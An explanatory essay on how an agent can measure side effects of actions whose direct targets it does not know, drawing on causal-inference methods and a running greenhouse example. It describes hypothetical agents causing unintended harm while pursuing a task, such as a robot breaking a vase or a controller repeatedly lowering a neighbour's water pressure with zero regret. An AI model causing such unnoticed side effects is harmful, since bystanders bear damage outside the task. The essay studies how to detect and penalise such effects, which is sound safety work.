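# Can an agent estimate its own side effects when it does not know what its actions change?

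## What does it mean not to know what one's actions change?

In the study of artificial agents, a side effect is a change that an agent's action makes to something outside its task. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) give the examples of a robot that breaks a vase while carrying a box across a room and a program that needlessly deletes files while removing a computer virus. They want agents to avoid such damage without anyone having to list in advance everything that must stay the same. They connect this problem to the frame problem in early AI research, which is the difficulty of formally stating everything that an action leaves unchanged.

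Designers have proposed impact measures, which reduce an agent's reward according to how much it has changed. Many of these compare the state the agent brought about with the state that would have followed had it done nothing. The agent may be unable to make that comparison because it may not know which parts of the world its action affects or how a change in one part spreads to others, and its sensors may not detect everything it changes. It also observes only one of the two outcomes, since on any one occasion it either acts or does not.

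How much this matters depends on what the agent wants to know. If it has pressed a button a thousand times and left it alone on a thousand comparable occasions, it can compare the averages of whatever it records, with hardly any theory of how the button works. To predict the effect of a button it has never pressed, it needs a much fuller theory of which variables the button will directly change and how the rest of the world will respond.

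### A greenhouse with one button

Take a computer that runs a greenhouse and has one button to press. X1 is soil moisture. X2 is plant growth, which is the controller's task. X3 is the water pressure at a neighbour's tap. Each is a variable, a quantity that can differ from one occasion to another, and each has a scale on which 0 is the ordinary level, so a negative value only means less than usual. When the controller does nothing, the variables follow these rules:

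X1 = noise

X2 = 0.5 X1 + noise

X3 = noise

The noises stand for everything else that affects the variables, such as weather, pests and other households. They are independent of one another, and each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

Doing nothing counts as an action, called the no-op, and every other action is compared with it. Krakovna and colleagues assume that it has the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. The no-op is a better baseline than the state a moment earlier because the world changes on its own. Soil dries out, for example, and water pressure drops in the evening when many households run baths. A controller that compared only the states before and after its action would count those changes as its own effects.

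Pressing the button raises moisture (X1) by 2 and lowers X3 by 1. The controller does not know about the effect on X3. The button does not directly affect plant growth (X2), but growth increases by 0.5 for each unit of moisture, so it rises by 1. The true effects on X1, X2 and X3 are therefore +2, +1 and −1.

### Rules, arrows and interventions

A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly influences. The greenhouse's graph has one arrow, from X1 to X2, and X3 is not connected to either. Most of the theory assumes that no chain of arrows leads back to the variable where it started. A variable's parents are its direct causes, the variables with arrows into it.

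The graph gives a way of breaking up the joint distribution, which is the probability of every combination of values. Squires, Wang and Uhler (2020), in *Permutation-Based Causal Structure Learning with Unknown Intervention Targets*, state the general form: the joint distribution is a product with one factor per variable, namely the distribution of that variable given its parents. For the greenhouse this is

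p(x1, x2, x3) = p(x1) · p(x2 | x1) · p(x3)

Each factor is one variable's rule. An intervention is a change to one or more of the rules, and the scheme is useful because of an added assumption, that every rule the intervention does not change stays exactly as it was. Pressing the button gives

p′(x1) · p(x2 | x1) · p′(x3)

with new rules for moisture and pressure and the old rule for growth. The plants respond to damp soil just as before. The soil is damper.

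The button's direct targets are moisture and pressure, because it changes the rules that determine them. A variable is affected if its distribution differs between the button and the no-op. All three variables are affected, but growth changes only because its cause does. Which variables count as direct targets depends on which variables the model includes. A valve, a pipe and a water main lie between the button and the neighbour's tap. In a model that included the flow in the main, the button might act directly on that flow and affect the tap only through it, but the −1 would be the same as before.

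When the rules are linear, arithmetic is enough to work out how a change spreads. *Learning Mixtures of Unknown Causal Interventions* (Kumar, Shiragur and Uhler, 2024) collects the weights on the arrows in a matrix A and the noises in a vector u. The variables v then satisfy v = Av + u, so v = (I − A)⁻¹u. If an action only adds constants to the noises, multiplying those constants by the same inverse matrix gives the final effects. In the greenhouse, the only nonzero entry of A is the 0.5 from X1 to X2, so the constants (2, 0, −1) produce the effects (2, 1, −1). To predict its effects this way, an agent needs both the constants and the matrix, and it can lack either one.

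The button's push on moisture is a soft intervention because it changes the rule that sets moisture without removing the influence of its existing causes. *Symmetries and Causality* (2026) defines a hard intervention as one that leaves its target with no parents, and a do-intervention as the special case that holds the target constant. Kumar and colleagues work with three types of intervention. A shift, like the greenhouse button, adds a constant to the mean of the noise and changes nothing else. A stochastic do cuts the incoming arrows and draws the variable's value from a new random source, and a plain do cuts the arrows and fixes the value. Squires and colleagues explain that a perfect gene knockout sets a gene's activity to zero regardless of the genes upstream, while a treatment that only dampens the gene leaves it dependent on them.

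Squires and colleagues also distinguish whether an intervention is hard from whether its targets are known. A chemical might completely silence a handful of genes without anyone knowing which ones. Soft interventions are often easier to carry out. *Scalable Intervention Target Estimation in Linear Models* (2021) gives the example of advertising systems, where engineers can modify a component without removing its dependence on its causes.

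### The size of a side effect

The side effect of an action a on a variable X_j is

E[X_j under a] − E[X_j under the no-op]

where E stands for the average over unlimited repetitions. The name applies only to variables outside the task, so the +1 in plant growth is the result the controller wanted and the −1 at the tap is a side effect. By the letter of the definition the +2 in soil moisture is one as well, although it is the means by which the plants grow and nobody minds it. The number alone does not tell the agent whether a change is objectionable. Krakovna and colleagues contrast the vase with an omelette: an agent can cross a room without breaking the vase, but it cannot make the omelette without breaking eggs.

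The drop at the tap is also an off-target effect, a direct change to a variable the agent did not mean to change. Many side effects are not off-target. If damp soil caused mould to grow on the greenhouse wall, the mould would be a side effect of the change the agent intended.

A difference in averages can miss a change. Suppose the controller adds a fertiliser that raises the response of growth to moisture from 0.5 to 0.8. Average moisture is 0, so average growth stays at 0 and the formula gives an effect of zero. But the variance of growth rises from 1.25 to 1.64, and the button, which shifts moisture by +2, now adds 1.6 to growth instead of 1. An agent that tried the button and the fertiliser separately and added their average effects would underestimate their combined effect.

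Comparing whole distributions detects the fertiliser's effect, because growth then counts as an affected variable even though its mean has not moved. Squires and colleagues construct a case that this comparison misses. One variable drives another with weight 1 and noise of variance 1, and the intervention halves the weight while raising the noise variance to 1.75. The driven variable follows the same bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 2, before and after the intervention. It is a direct target, because its rule has changed, but it is not an affected variable. The change shows only in its covariance with its cause, which falls from 1 to 0.5, so an agent that checks each variable separately would miss it.

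### What the agent may be ignorant of

The greenhouse controller does not know its targets, the variables its action changes directly. Because it assumes the button acts on moisture alone, it could have the whole graph right, including the weight on the arrow, and still predict an effect of 0 on the neighbour's tap.

An agent can know what its actions change directly without knowing how those changes spread. A controller might be certain that the button adds 2 to moisture and nothing directly to growth, yet have no idea how moisture affects plants. It would then have no basis for predicting the indirect +1 to growth, or for ruling out that wet soil rots the roots.

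The agent may also change variables it does not measure. With no gauge on the neighbour's tap, no number of presses will reveal the −1, because the readings for moisture and growth would look the same whether the pressure fell by 1, by 100 or not at all. An unmeasured variable can also mislead the agent by affecting two variables that it does measure. Sunshine, for example, might both dry the soil and speed up growth, so the relationship between moisture and growth on days when the controller did nothing would misrepresent the effect of watering. The greenhouse example excludes this by having independent noises, each acting on only one variable, so that no hidden common cause exists. Kumar and colleagues call this assumption causal sufficiency, and it is a strong one to make about a real greenhouse.

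All of this assumes that the button does the same thing each time, and it may not. Choo, Shiragur and Uhler (2024), in *Causal Discovery under Off-Target Interventions*, model each action as a probability distribution over sets of variables. Each attempt draws one set and intervenes on it, and that set need not include the variable the experimenter aimed at. Their guarantees assume that the experimenter knows enough about these distributions and can see which variables each attempt hit, though they acknowledge that the second assumption may fail in many real applications. Kumar and Sinha (2022), in *Disentangling Mixtures of Unknown Causal Interventions*, study pooled data from units that received different unknown interventions. They show by example that the separate interventions cannot in general be recovered from the pool, but recovery is possible under extra assumptions about the network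 and the set of interventions.

In the greenhouse, a sticking valve could make a button's effect vary from press to press. Suppose half of all presses lower the neighbour's pressure by 2 and the other half leave it alone. The average effect is still −1, so a controller that kept only averages could not tell this button from the steady button, which lowers the pressure by 1 every time, though the neighbour could.

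### Gene editing and psychology

Geneticists meet every one of these difficulties in CRISPR editing. *Off-target effects in CRISPR-Cas genome editing for human therapeutics* (Kalter, Fuster-García and colleagues, 2025) describes the mechanism. A guide molecule carrying a sequence of 20 to 24 letters leads a cutting enzyme to the matching stretch of DNA, and the cell repairs the cut, often with small insertions or deletions. But the enzyme also cuts at sites that only resemble the target. Repair errors at these sites can disrupt other genes and may turn a cell cancerous. No current method eliminates these off-target cuts.

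Naoe, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive assessment of on- and off-target mutagenesis via lipid nanoparticle delivery*, show how hard it is to find out where a gene editor cuts. They tested two guides for a possible treatment of Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a hereditary muscle disease. None of the prediction programs they compared against cuts observed in a test tube was both sensitive and precise. Those that found nearly all the real sites also returned a large number of false ones. The team then combined sequence similarity, test-tube cuts and mutations in human stem cells, and identified 11 off-target sites, ten of them due to one guide. Only two of the sites appeared in every sample that had received that guide. The team suspects that its sequencing was not deep enough to catch the others each time, so this is weak evidence that the sites themselves vary between occasions.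 However, more sensitive sequencing did find different editing rates in different cell lines.

Knowing the sites is not enough to know their consequences. One lay in a gene that, in rare cases, has fused with another gene involved in leukaemia. Naoe and colleagues thought its clinical relevance was limited but that it was reasonable to include in any follow-up. Other stretches of the genome are so repetitive that sequencing machines cannot place the fragments reliably, so part of the system goes almost unobserved. *Mixed-Integer Programming for Causal Discovery with Unknown Hard-Intervention Targets* (2026) mentions a similar problem with chemical treatments, which may directly alter mechanisms beyond the ones the experimenter had in mind.

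Psychologists call an intervention "fat-handed" when it changes more than its target. *Causal inference on human behaviour* (Bailey, Jung and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a new diet that changes how many calories a person eats but may also change their vitamin intake, when both affect body mass. Eronen and Bringmann (2021), in *The Theory Crisis in Psychology*, think this problem is typical when researchers try to manipulate mental states. Nobody can currently make a person feel a loss of control without also disturbing motivation, attention or anxiety. In experiments on self-control, participants who resist a plate of cookies may end up annoyed as well as depleted, and either could explain why they then do badly on a puzzle. A geneticist can sequence the cells afterwards, but psychologists have to rely on self-reports and behaviour, which makes it hard even to check what the intervention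 changed.

A trial of the diet can still measure how the diet affects body mass, but not how cutting calories alone would affect it, because nobody in the trial only cut calories.

### What data can and cannot settle

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind, together with stated assumptions, would determine it uniquely. *Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (2026) explains that an effect is not identifiable when two causal models satisfy the same assumptions and produce the same observed distribution but give different values for the effect. More data of that kind cannot help, because both models fit any amount of it, as in the example of the tap without a gauge.

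Causal models that fit the available data equally well form an equivalence class. Suppose the greenhouse noises are Gaussian, and the controller knows neither their variances nor whether moisture drives growth or growth drives moisture. Records from days when the controller does nothing then fit the true model and a reversed one, in which growth drives moisture (X1 = 0.4 X2 + noise of variance 0.8), equally well. Under the true model, adding 2 units of moisture raises growth by 1, while under the reversed model it has no effect on growth. If the noises were not Gaussian, the controller could identify the direction from the records, according to an earlier result that Kumar and colleagues cite, so the size of the class depends on the assumptions as well as the data.

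When an agent repeatedly chooses an action and collects a reward, its regret is the total reward it loses by not always taking the best action. Regret is the usual performance measure for causal bandits, which are methods that use a causal graph to find the best action sooner. If the greenhouse's reward is plant growth, each round in which the controller does nothing adds 1 to its expected regret. A controller that presses the button every round has no regret, even though it keeps the neighbour's water pressure 1 lower throughout.

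## Can the agent measure its side effects without knowing its targets?

It can, provided that it may repeat the action, has a sensor on the variable in question and lets chance decide when to act. Let the greenhouse controller toss a coin at the start of each round, press the button on heads and do nothing on tails. The coin has no connection with the weather, the pests or the other households, so these differ between the two sets of rounds only by luck, which matters less as the rounds mount up. For each variable it records, the controller then computes

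(mean of X_j over the presses) − (mean of X_j over the no-ops)

The expected value of this difference is the effect defined earlier. It includes everything the press does to X_j, whether directly or through other variables, and calculating the difference requires neither the causal graph nor the direct targets. *Identification and Estimation of Heterogeneous Interference Effects under Unknown Network* (Zhang, Onnela and colleagues, 2025) restates the standard result that, under random assignment, the difference in sample means is an unbiased estimate of the average effect if each unit's outcome depends only on its own treatment.

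After 200 presses and 200 no-ops, the standard error for the neighbour's tap pressure (X3) is √(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.1, so the estimated effect will be about −1, give or take 0.2. The controller believed that the button acted on moisture alone, so it expected 0, which is about ten standard errors away. Collecting this evidence means lowering the neighbour's pressure 200 times. The estimate for moisture will be near +2 with the same margin, and the estimate for growth near +1 with a margin of 0.22, because growth is a little noisier. The controller can't tell from these three estimates that growth changed only because moisture did, since a button that acted directly on all three variables could produce the same averages.

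### Many actions and many variables

An agent with ten buttons and a hundred sensors has a thousand comparisons to make, and about 45 of them would miss by more than two standard errors through luck alone. To have all of them right at once it needs more trials. Let there be K actions and m variables, with n trials of each action and n of the no-op, and let σ be the standard deviation of the noise. If the noise is Gaussian, the error in one difference of means has variance 2σ²/n, and

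P(error larger than ε) ≤ 2 exp(−nε² / 4σ²)

The chance that at least one of the Km comparisons misses by more than ε is at most the sum of their separate chances, 2Km exp(−nε² / 4σ²). This holds even though all the actions share the same no-op trials and the variables may be correlated. Requiring the sum to be no larger than δ and solving for n gives

n ≥ (4σ²/ε²) ln(2Km/δ)

With σ = 1, ε = 0.2, K = 10, m = 100 and δ = 0.05, n is about 1,060, or 11,660 trials in all, counting the no-ops. Adding sensors to track 10,000 variables instead of 100 raises n only to about 1,520, but halving ε to 0.1 for more precision quadruples n to about 4,240. The formula is also conservative. For a single action and a single variable, it gives 369, while an exact Gaussian calculation gives about 190.

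### What breaks the comparison

The coin toss is the most important part of the method. Suppose the controller instead presses whenever the soil would otherwise be drier than usual. Without the presses, moisture would have averaged −0.8 in those rounds and +0.8 in the others. The presses raise the first average to 1.2, so comparing the two groups gives an effect of 0.4 instead of 2. Recording the dryness beforehand would not fix the estimate, because this controller always presses when the soil is dry, which leaves no dry rounds without a press for comparison. In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the action an agent is inclined to take can depend on both the current state and a confounder that nobody observes, and choosing the action by coin toss removes both influences.

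Using a coin to choose between pressing the button and doing nothing also handles some changes in the world over time. A controller that did all its no-ops in the morning and all its presses in the evening would mistake the effect of evening baths for an effect of the button. Random order spreads the baths over both groups. It does not help if the button's own effect changes, say because a pipe corrodes, since the old trials then no longer measure the current effect.

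Effects that outlast their round are harder to measure. Suppose a press lowers the neighbour's pressure by 1 in its own round and by 0.5 in the next. Half of the presses and half of the no-ops come right after a press, so the leftover drop is the same on average in both groups. The estimate is still −1, which is correct for the immediate effect of one press. But a controller that pressed in every round would lower the pressure by 1.5, and comparing single rounds would not reveal the extra 0.5. The controller could leave gaps between trials, or randomise whole days instead of rounds.

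The comparison still misses changes in variables without a sensor and changes that don't affect the mean, such as the fertiliser's. The controller can also compare variances, but these are harder to estimate. With 200 trials of each, the estimate of the fertiliser's 0.39 change in the variance of growth has a standard error of about 0.21, so a test at the usual 5 per cent level would detect the change only about half the time.

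### When the units affect one another

An agent that acts on many people or machines at once can also affect the ones it uses for comparison. Statisticians call this interference. *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (Bhadra and Schweinberger, 2025) describes two ways this can happen, using the example of an advertisement for designer clothes. In spillover, a teenager who has seen the advertisement passes it on to a friend. In contagion, the friend sees the teenager wearing the clothes and buys them too.

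Suppose 1,000 greenhouses draw on one water main, and each controller's press lowers the pressure at all 1,000 taps by 0.001. If every controller pressed, the pressure would fall by 1 at every tap. In a randomised trial where 500 of them press, the pressure falls by 0.5 at every tap, whether or not its controller pressed, so the difference in mean pressure between the two groups is 0.

That 0 is the correct value of the expected direct effect, which is what a unit's own treatment does to it, averaged over the random treatment of everyone else. *Average versus expected causal effects under interference* (Karwa, Airoldi and Rubin, 2026) shows that when each unit receives the treatment by an independent coin toss, the difference in weighted means is an unbiased estimate of this effect. Calculating it doesn't require knowing who affects whom. But the neighbours of the greenhouses care about the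 total treatment effect, the difference between treating everyone and treating no one.

Yu, Airoldi and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating Total Treatment Effect in Randomized Experiments with Unknown Network Structure*, estimate this total without the network, on the assumption that effects add up. With z_i equal to 1 if unit i receives the treatment and 0 if not, its outcome is

Y_i = α_i + β_i z_i + Σ_k γ_ki z_k

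Here α_i is the unit's baseline, β_i the effect of its own treatment and γ_ki the effect on it of treating unit k. Every pair may have its own γ, so the model can hold far more unknowns than there are readings, and nobody could fit it. The total needs much less. If effects add up, treating a random share p of the units produces, on average, a share p of the total effect, so the estimate is

(average outcome in the trial − average baseline) / p

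For the greenhouses this is (−0.5 − 0) / 0.5 = −1. Yu and colleagues explain the method by defining each unit's "influence" as the sum of its effects on itself and on all other units. The treated units are a random sample, so their average influence estimates the population average. The estimate is noisier when a few units affect many others.

Yu and colleagues prove that additivity is not enough without a baseline, at least for estimators that weight each outcome by that unit's own treatment. They consider this kind because an experimenter who does not know the network cannot weight an outcome by the treatment of the unit's neighbours. Such an estimator is unbiased only if the experiment always gives connected units the same treatment. On a fully connected network, that would mean treating everyone or no one, which leaves no comparison group, and they conclude that no unbiased estimator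 of this kind exists there. In the shared main example, 1,000 taps that all read 0.5 low might ordinarily have low pressure. The baseline must also stay the same during the trial. Yu and colleagues give the example of a vaccine trial in which it changes because a new variant of the virus becomes dominant between the baseline survey and the final count.

Additivity fails when effects saturate, or appear only once enough neighbours have received the treatment. If there is no restriction on how units affect one another, each of n units has a potential outcome for every one of the 2ⁿ ways of assigning the treatment. A trial reveals only one of these outcomes per unit, so the causal effects are not identifiable. *Staggered Rollout Designs Enable Causal Inference Under Interference Without Network Knowledge* (Cortez, Eichhorn and Yu, 2022) lets outcomes depend on combinations of up to β treated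 neighbours. The average outcome is then a polynomial of degree β in the share treated, and β + 1 measurements at different shares determine it. A company might release a feature to 1, 2, 5, 10 and then 20 per cent of its users and extrapolate to all of them. When only a few units can be treated, the design in *Analysis of Two-Stage Rollout Designs with Clustering for Causal Inference* (2024) confines the rollout to a subset of the population. These methods still largely cannot handle thresholds and saturation.

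The experimenter has treated 20 per cent of units, and has only the assumed polynomial to predict what would happen if everybody were treated. Karwa and colleagues show how hard estimation becomes without such an assumption. To learn what treatment does to a unit whose neighbours are all untreated, the experimenter needs treated units with no treated neighbours. If a fair coin decides each unit's treatment, on average one in 2,048 units with ten neighbours will qualify, and about one in two million with twenty. No unbiased estimator avoids this problem under simple randomisation. An experimenter who knows the network can deliberately leave neighbours untreated, which raises the proportion to at least one in 22 for units with ten neighbours.

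Two papers from 2025 make other assumptions in place of a known network. In *On Evolution-Based Models for Experimentation Under Interference*, Shirani and Bayati (2025) follow the whole population over several rounds and learn how the distribution of outcomes in one round and the new treatments determine the distribution in the next. They point out that randomisation also helps here, because treating random people activates a representative sample of the hidden links between people. The method fails under strong time trends or if the treatment alters the links.

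Zhang and colleagues study hospitals that treat strokes by removing blood clots. A hospital with this service also helps patients who arrive first at neighbouring hospitals, but transfer records measure this influence poorly because patients move between hospitals for many reasons. The team assumes only that the true network of influence has the same clusters of hospitals as the transfer records. In their model, the effects of one cluster on another are then identifiable if and only if different clusters have different effects. If two clusters affected a third equally, researchers could not separate their contributions using the data. This fits Bhadra and Schweinberger's general conclusion that direct effects can be estimated without knowing the network, while indirect effects are harder to estimate.

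### Which of these changes did the agent cause?

All of these methods produce averages. An agent might also want to know which of the changes it has just seen were its own doing. In *Did I Do That?*, Corcoll, Mohamed and Vicente (2021) trained a neural network called the Controlled Effect Network to identify those changes in images of simple games.

They reject two obvious definitions. If a change counts as the agent's whenever some other action would have led to a different one, an agent standing idle beside a box controls the box, since it could have pushed it. Comparing with the no-op fails, in their view, because doing nothing has consequences too. An agent that stays put beside a bomb loses health, and a comparison of staying put with itself can never attribute the loss to staying put. Their definition borrows from research on how people assign blame, which suggests that people compare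 what happened with what is normal:

controlled effect of an action = change under that action − average change over all available actions

When the controlled effect is used to measure side effects, an action's score depends on which other actions are available. If the greenhouse controller can only press, which lowers the tap pressure by 1, or do nothing, the average change is −0.5, so the press receives −0.5 and the no-op +0.5. If a third action lowers the pressure by 5, the average becomes −2 and the press has a controlled effect of +1, even though it still lowers the pressure by 1. Subtracting the no-op's controlled effect from the action's fixes this, because the average cancels and the press receives −1.

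The network learns the two parts without labels. One branch takes the current image and the action as input, while the other takes only the image. Training optimizes the two branches to predict the change together, and the image-only branch to predict as much of it as possible alone. The image-only branch learns to predict the average change, and the other branch learns the remainder, which depends on the action.

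Corcoll and colleagues tested their method in four environments. In Spiders, a spider moves independently of the agent. In Clusters, the agent pushes coloured boxes, and in Lights, it presses buttons that switch on distant lamps. The fourth is the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. They compared their method with the Attentive Dynamics Model, which finds the parts of an image that help it predict which action the agent took. For each method, they trained classifiers to tell how each object had changed, using only the pixels the method had marked as controlled. They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines misses and false alarms and equals 1 when there are none. A low score is better for the spider and for the skull in *Montezuma's Revenge*, because the agent does not control them.

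| Environment | Object | Controlled Effect Network | Attentive Dynamics Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiders | agent | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Spiders | spider | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Clusters | agent | 0.76 | 0.28 |
| Clusters | box | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| Lights | button | 0.93 | 0.33 |
| Lights | lamp | 0.93 | 0.41 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | agent | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | skull | 0.19 | 0.20 |

The boxes and lamps matter most here because they are things the agent changes besides itself. The Attentive Dynamics Model predicted the action correctly about 88 per cent of the time but still missed them. Corcoll and colleagues had expected trouble with the boxes, because the agent's own movement is enough to identify the action, and training a model to predict actions therefore doesn't teach it to attend to anything else. The scores in Clusters have spreads of about 0.4, so the advantage there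 is less certain than the averages alone would indicate.

The network can detect only changes that appear in the agent's observations, and it needs data in which the agent has tried many actions, ideally at random. Corcoll and colleagues built it to encourage exploration, by rewarding agents for finding new things to control, and did not test it as a penalty. In *Disentangling causal effects for hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2020), a forerunner of the method, separating out the agent's own changes made it slower to learn to pick up a ball when nothing else moved. When other creatures roamed the room, the agent without the separation got worse with each creature added, while the agent with it performed about as well as before.

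*Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) makes the same separation in a different way. Its counterfactual world model starts from what happened and predicts what would have happened if the agent had acted differently but chance events had stayed the same. In a browser game where a dinosaur jumps over cacti, the model keeps the cacti where they were and changes only the jump. Agents trained with it hit 3.8 per cent of obstacles on average, against 7.9 per cent for agents trained with an ordinary model that generates each future from scratch, though the ordinary model's results varied enormously between runs.

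Such a model can improve an agent's play without being right about any single occasion. Suppose the tap reads u when the controller does nothing, where u is that round's noise. A press might make it read −1 + u or −1 − u. Since u is as likely to be positive as negative, both rules give the same readings over any number of trials and the same average effect of −1. But if the tap reads −1.7 after a press, it would have read −0.7 without the press under the first rule and +0.7 under the second. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that several causal models can fit the same environment, and they prove that any of them gives unbiased updates in their training method. To know how it affected the neighbour on a particular occasion, an agent would have to choose between those models.

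### What knowing the targets adds

A randomised comparison gives the effects of the actions the agent tried, in the conditions in which it tried them. Karwa and colleagues stress that, without a model linking different outcomes, the agent can't learn anything about one outcome by observing another. Ten buttons allow 1,023 combinations besides the no-op, and testing every one to the precision used above would take about 1.56 million trials instead of 11,660.

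Knowing the targets can make most of those trials unnecessary. Suppose the controller has tested its button and the fertiliser separately, and knows that the button changes only the rules for moisture and pressure, and that the fertiliser changes only the rule for growth. It can then take each rule from the trials in which that rule changed. Multiplying the 2 units of moisture from the button trials by the weight of 0.8 from the fertiliser trials gives the +1.6 for growth that adding the separate effects would miss. If two actions changed the same rule, the controller would also have to know how the changes combine.

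Knowing which rule the fertiliser alters also helps when conditions change. In a wet summer, with moisture averaging +2, the fertiliser would add 0.6 to average growth instead of nothing, and a controller with this knowledge could predict that before the rain came.

It also saves trials on actions the agent has already tried. If the button affects growth only through moisture, and long records of no-op days have established a weight of 0.5 on the arrow from moisture to growth, the controller can estimate the effect on growth by halving the measured rise in moisture. If no hidden common cause distorts the records, 40 presses and 40 no-ops give as precise an estimate for growth as 200 of each did before. But if the button also chilled the roots, this estimate would stay near +1 however many trials the agent ran, while directly comparing growth after presses and no-ops would detect the damage.

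## How can the agent find out which variables an action hits directly?

The data from presses and no-ops that measure the button's effects also contain information about which variables it hits directly. This information is in how the variables move together under each action, which their averages don't capture. Pressing the button changes only the rules for the variables it hits directly, so every other variable keeps the same distribution given its direct causes, however much those causes change. Researchers call this property invariance.

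Average growth is 1 higher after a press than after a no-op. But among rounds with moisture 1, growth averages 0.5 with the same spread whether or not the controller pressed. Pressing makes no difference to growth at any other fixed level of moisture either, so the button affects growth only by wetting the soil. Moisture, however, is on average 1.6 higher after a press even among rounds with equal growth. When growth is X2, average moisture is 0.4 X2 after a no-op and 2 + 0.4 (X2 − 1), or 1.6 + 0.4 X2, after a press.

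### A test that does not need the graph

To check growth, the controller had to hold moisture fixed, and it may not know that growth depends on moisture. Squires and colleagues get round this by trying every possible set of other variables. Write p for a distribution under the no-op and p′ for the same distribution under the action. They count X_i as a target if

p′(x_i | x_S) ≠ p(x_i | x_S) for every set S of the other variables

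The empty set counts too. A single set that makes the difference disappear is enough to clear the variable. In the greenhouse, a press changes the averages as follows:

| Variable | Nothing held fixed | X1 fixed | X2 fixed | X3 fixed | Both others fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1, moisture | +2 | – | +1.6 | +2 | +1.6 |
| X2, growth | +1 | 0 | – | +1 | 0 |
| X3, tap pressure | −1 | −1 | −1 | – | −1 |

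The zeros show that growth is affected by the action but is not a target. Moisture and tap pressure change in every column, so they are the targets. The controller had assumed that its button acted only on moisture, but it now has evidence that the button also acts directly on the neighbour's water.

With Gaussian data, the controller can make each comparison by fitting a regression line under each action and testing whether the coefficients and residual variance are the same. For other data, it can fit a flexible curve and compare the residuals. These comparisons are sometimes less precise than comparing averages. With 200 presses and 200 no-ops, the estimated change in growth at a fixed moisture has a standard error of 0.14, against 0.11 for the raw change. If the button also raised growth directly by 0.1, the controller would usually miss it. The fertiliser is easier to detect this way.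 It changes the slope of growth on moisture by three standard errors, so comparing slopes would detect it about 85 per cent of the time, against about half the time for comparing variances.

Without a moisture sensor, the controller would have nothing to hold fixed that could clear growth, and growth would count as a direct target.

### When the test finds the right targets

If there are no hidden common causes, then with unlimited data the test never counts a non-target as a target, because one of the sets it checks is the variable's direct causes. But it can miss a target X_i if, for some set S, the distribution of X_i given x_S is the same under the action and the no-op. Direct I-faithfulness is the assumption that this never happens, where I is the list of each action's targets.

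Under this assumption, Squires and colleagues show that a controller with unlimited data can identify the targets. It can also narrow down the causal graph to the same equivalence class as if it had been told the targets.

Before this theorem, *Causal Network Learning from Multiple Interventions of Unknown Manipulated Targets* (2016) had warned that interventions might be useless for learning the graph if their targets were unknown. It gave an example in which the data determine the graph only if the target is known. The theorem does not fully remove that concern, because Squires and colleagues also give a counterexample in which direct I-faithfulness fails and the data fit two different graphs with different targets. Methods that start from known targets do not need to assume direct I-faithfulness.

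An exact violation requires a coincidence. In a linear Gaussian model, weights and noise levels drawn at random would produce one with probability zero. Near violations matter more in practice. *Causal Structure Learning* (Squires and Uhler, 2022) discusses them for the corresponding assumption about graphs, which fails when a variable's influences along two paths cancel out. An agent with a small sample cannot distinguish near cancellation from exact cancellation. Guarantees for finite data therefore need the stronger assumption that dependences stay some minimum distance from zero, and a large share of possible models may violate it.

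### The action as part of the graph

Researchers often draw each action as an extra node in the causal graph, with an arrow to each of its targets. The greenhouse graph then has a button node with arrows to moisture and tap pressure, and it keeps its existing arrow from moisture to growth.

If the button is a node in the causal graph, its direct targets are the variables its arrows point to, so the controller can find them by learning the graph. It puts all its rounds into one table and adds a column for the button, which is 1 for presses and 0 for no-ops. If growth at a given moisture has the same distribution under both actions, then growth is independent of this column given moisture. Algorithms that learn graphs from passive records already test for such independences, so the controller can run one of them on the enlarged table. It only has to forbid arrows into the button node, which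 is safe here because a coin flip decides when the controller presses. The Joint Causal Inference framework of Mooij, Magliacane and Claassen generalises this approach to many kinds of data set.

The extra node also helps to determine the direction of the other arrows. From records of no-op days, the controller could not tell whether moisture drives growth or growth drives moisture. If growth drove moisture, a button that acted directly only on moisture and tap pressure could not change growth. Growth does change, so in the reversed model the button must act directly on growth as well. It must also push growth up by 1 and moisture by 1.6, exactly the combination that leaves growth unchanged at every given level of moisture. Direct I-faithfulness rules out this coincidence, so the controller can conclude from the presses that moisture drives growth.

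### Searching for the graph and the targets together

Trying every set is feasible for three variables but not for many. With 100 variables, there are 2⁹⁹ (about 6 × 10²⁹) sets to try for each variable. Practical algorithms search for the graph and the targets together, so they need to check each variable only against its supposed parents.

The algorithm of Squires and colleagues, UT-IGSP, searches over orders of the variables in which causes must come before their effects. For a given order, it uses the no-op data to draw an arrow from an earlier to a later variable if the two remain dependent when it holds fixed all the others that come before the later one. It then compares each variable's distribution given its parents in this graph under the action and the no-op, and counts the variable as a target if the distributions differ. The score of the order is

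number of arrows + number of targets

with the targets added up over all actions. The algorithm reverses arrows whose two ends otherwise have the same parents, moves to a new order whenever this lowers the score, and stops when it finds no improvement. In the greenhouse, every order with moisture before growth has one arrow and two targets, for a score of 3. With growth first, the algorithm needs the third target and the score is 4.

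As the amount of data grows, UT-IGSP converges to the right equivalence class and the right targets. This requires that there are no hidden common causes and that a stronger form of faithfulness holds, under which every difference between action and no-op that the graph allows occurs. On sparse graphs, it takes less than a second for 20 variables and about 20 seconds for 100. In simulations from 2020, with 20 variables and five actions that each had one known target and up to three unknown ones, it missed fewer than 0.04 targets on average, so almost all its mistakes were false alarms. An older algorithm that assumed the stated targets were the only ones got much worse as the number of off-target effects rose.

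Brouillard, Lachapelle and colleagues (2020), in *Differentiable Causal Discovery from Interventional Data*, use neural networks instead of independence tests. Their method, DCDI, has a network for each variable that takes the supposed parents as input and outputs the variable's distribution. A switch for each pair of action and variable determines whether the variable is a target. While the switch is off, the variable uses the same network as under the no-op. Turning it on gives the variable a separate network for that action. DCDI looks for the graph and the switches that maximise

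fit − λ · (number of arrows) − λ_R · (number of targets)

where the fit is the average log-likelihood of the data under each action, summed over the actions. The last term is necessary because a separate network can never fit worse than a shared one, so without a penalty DCDI could turn on every switch.

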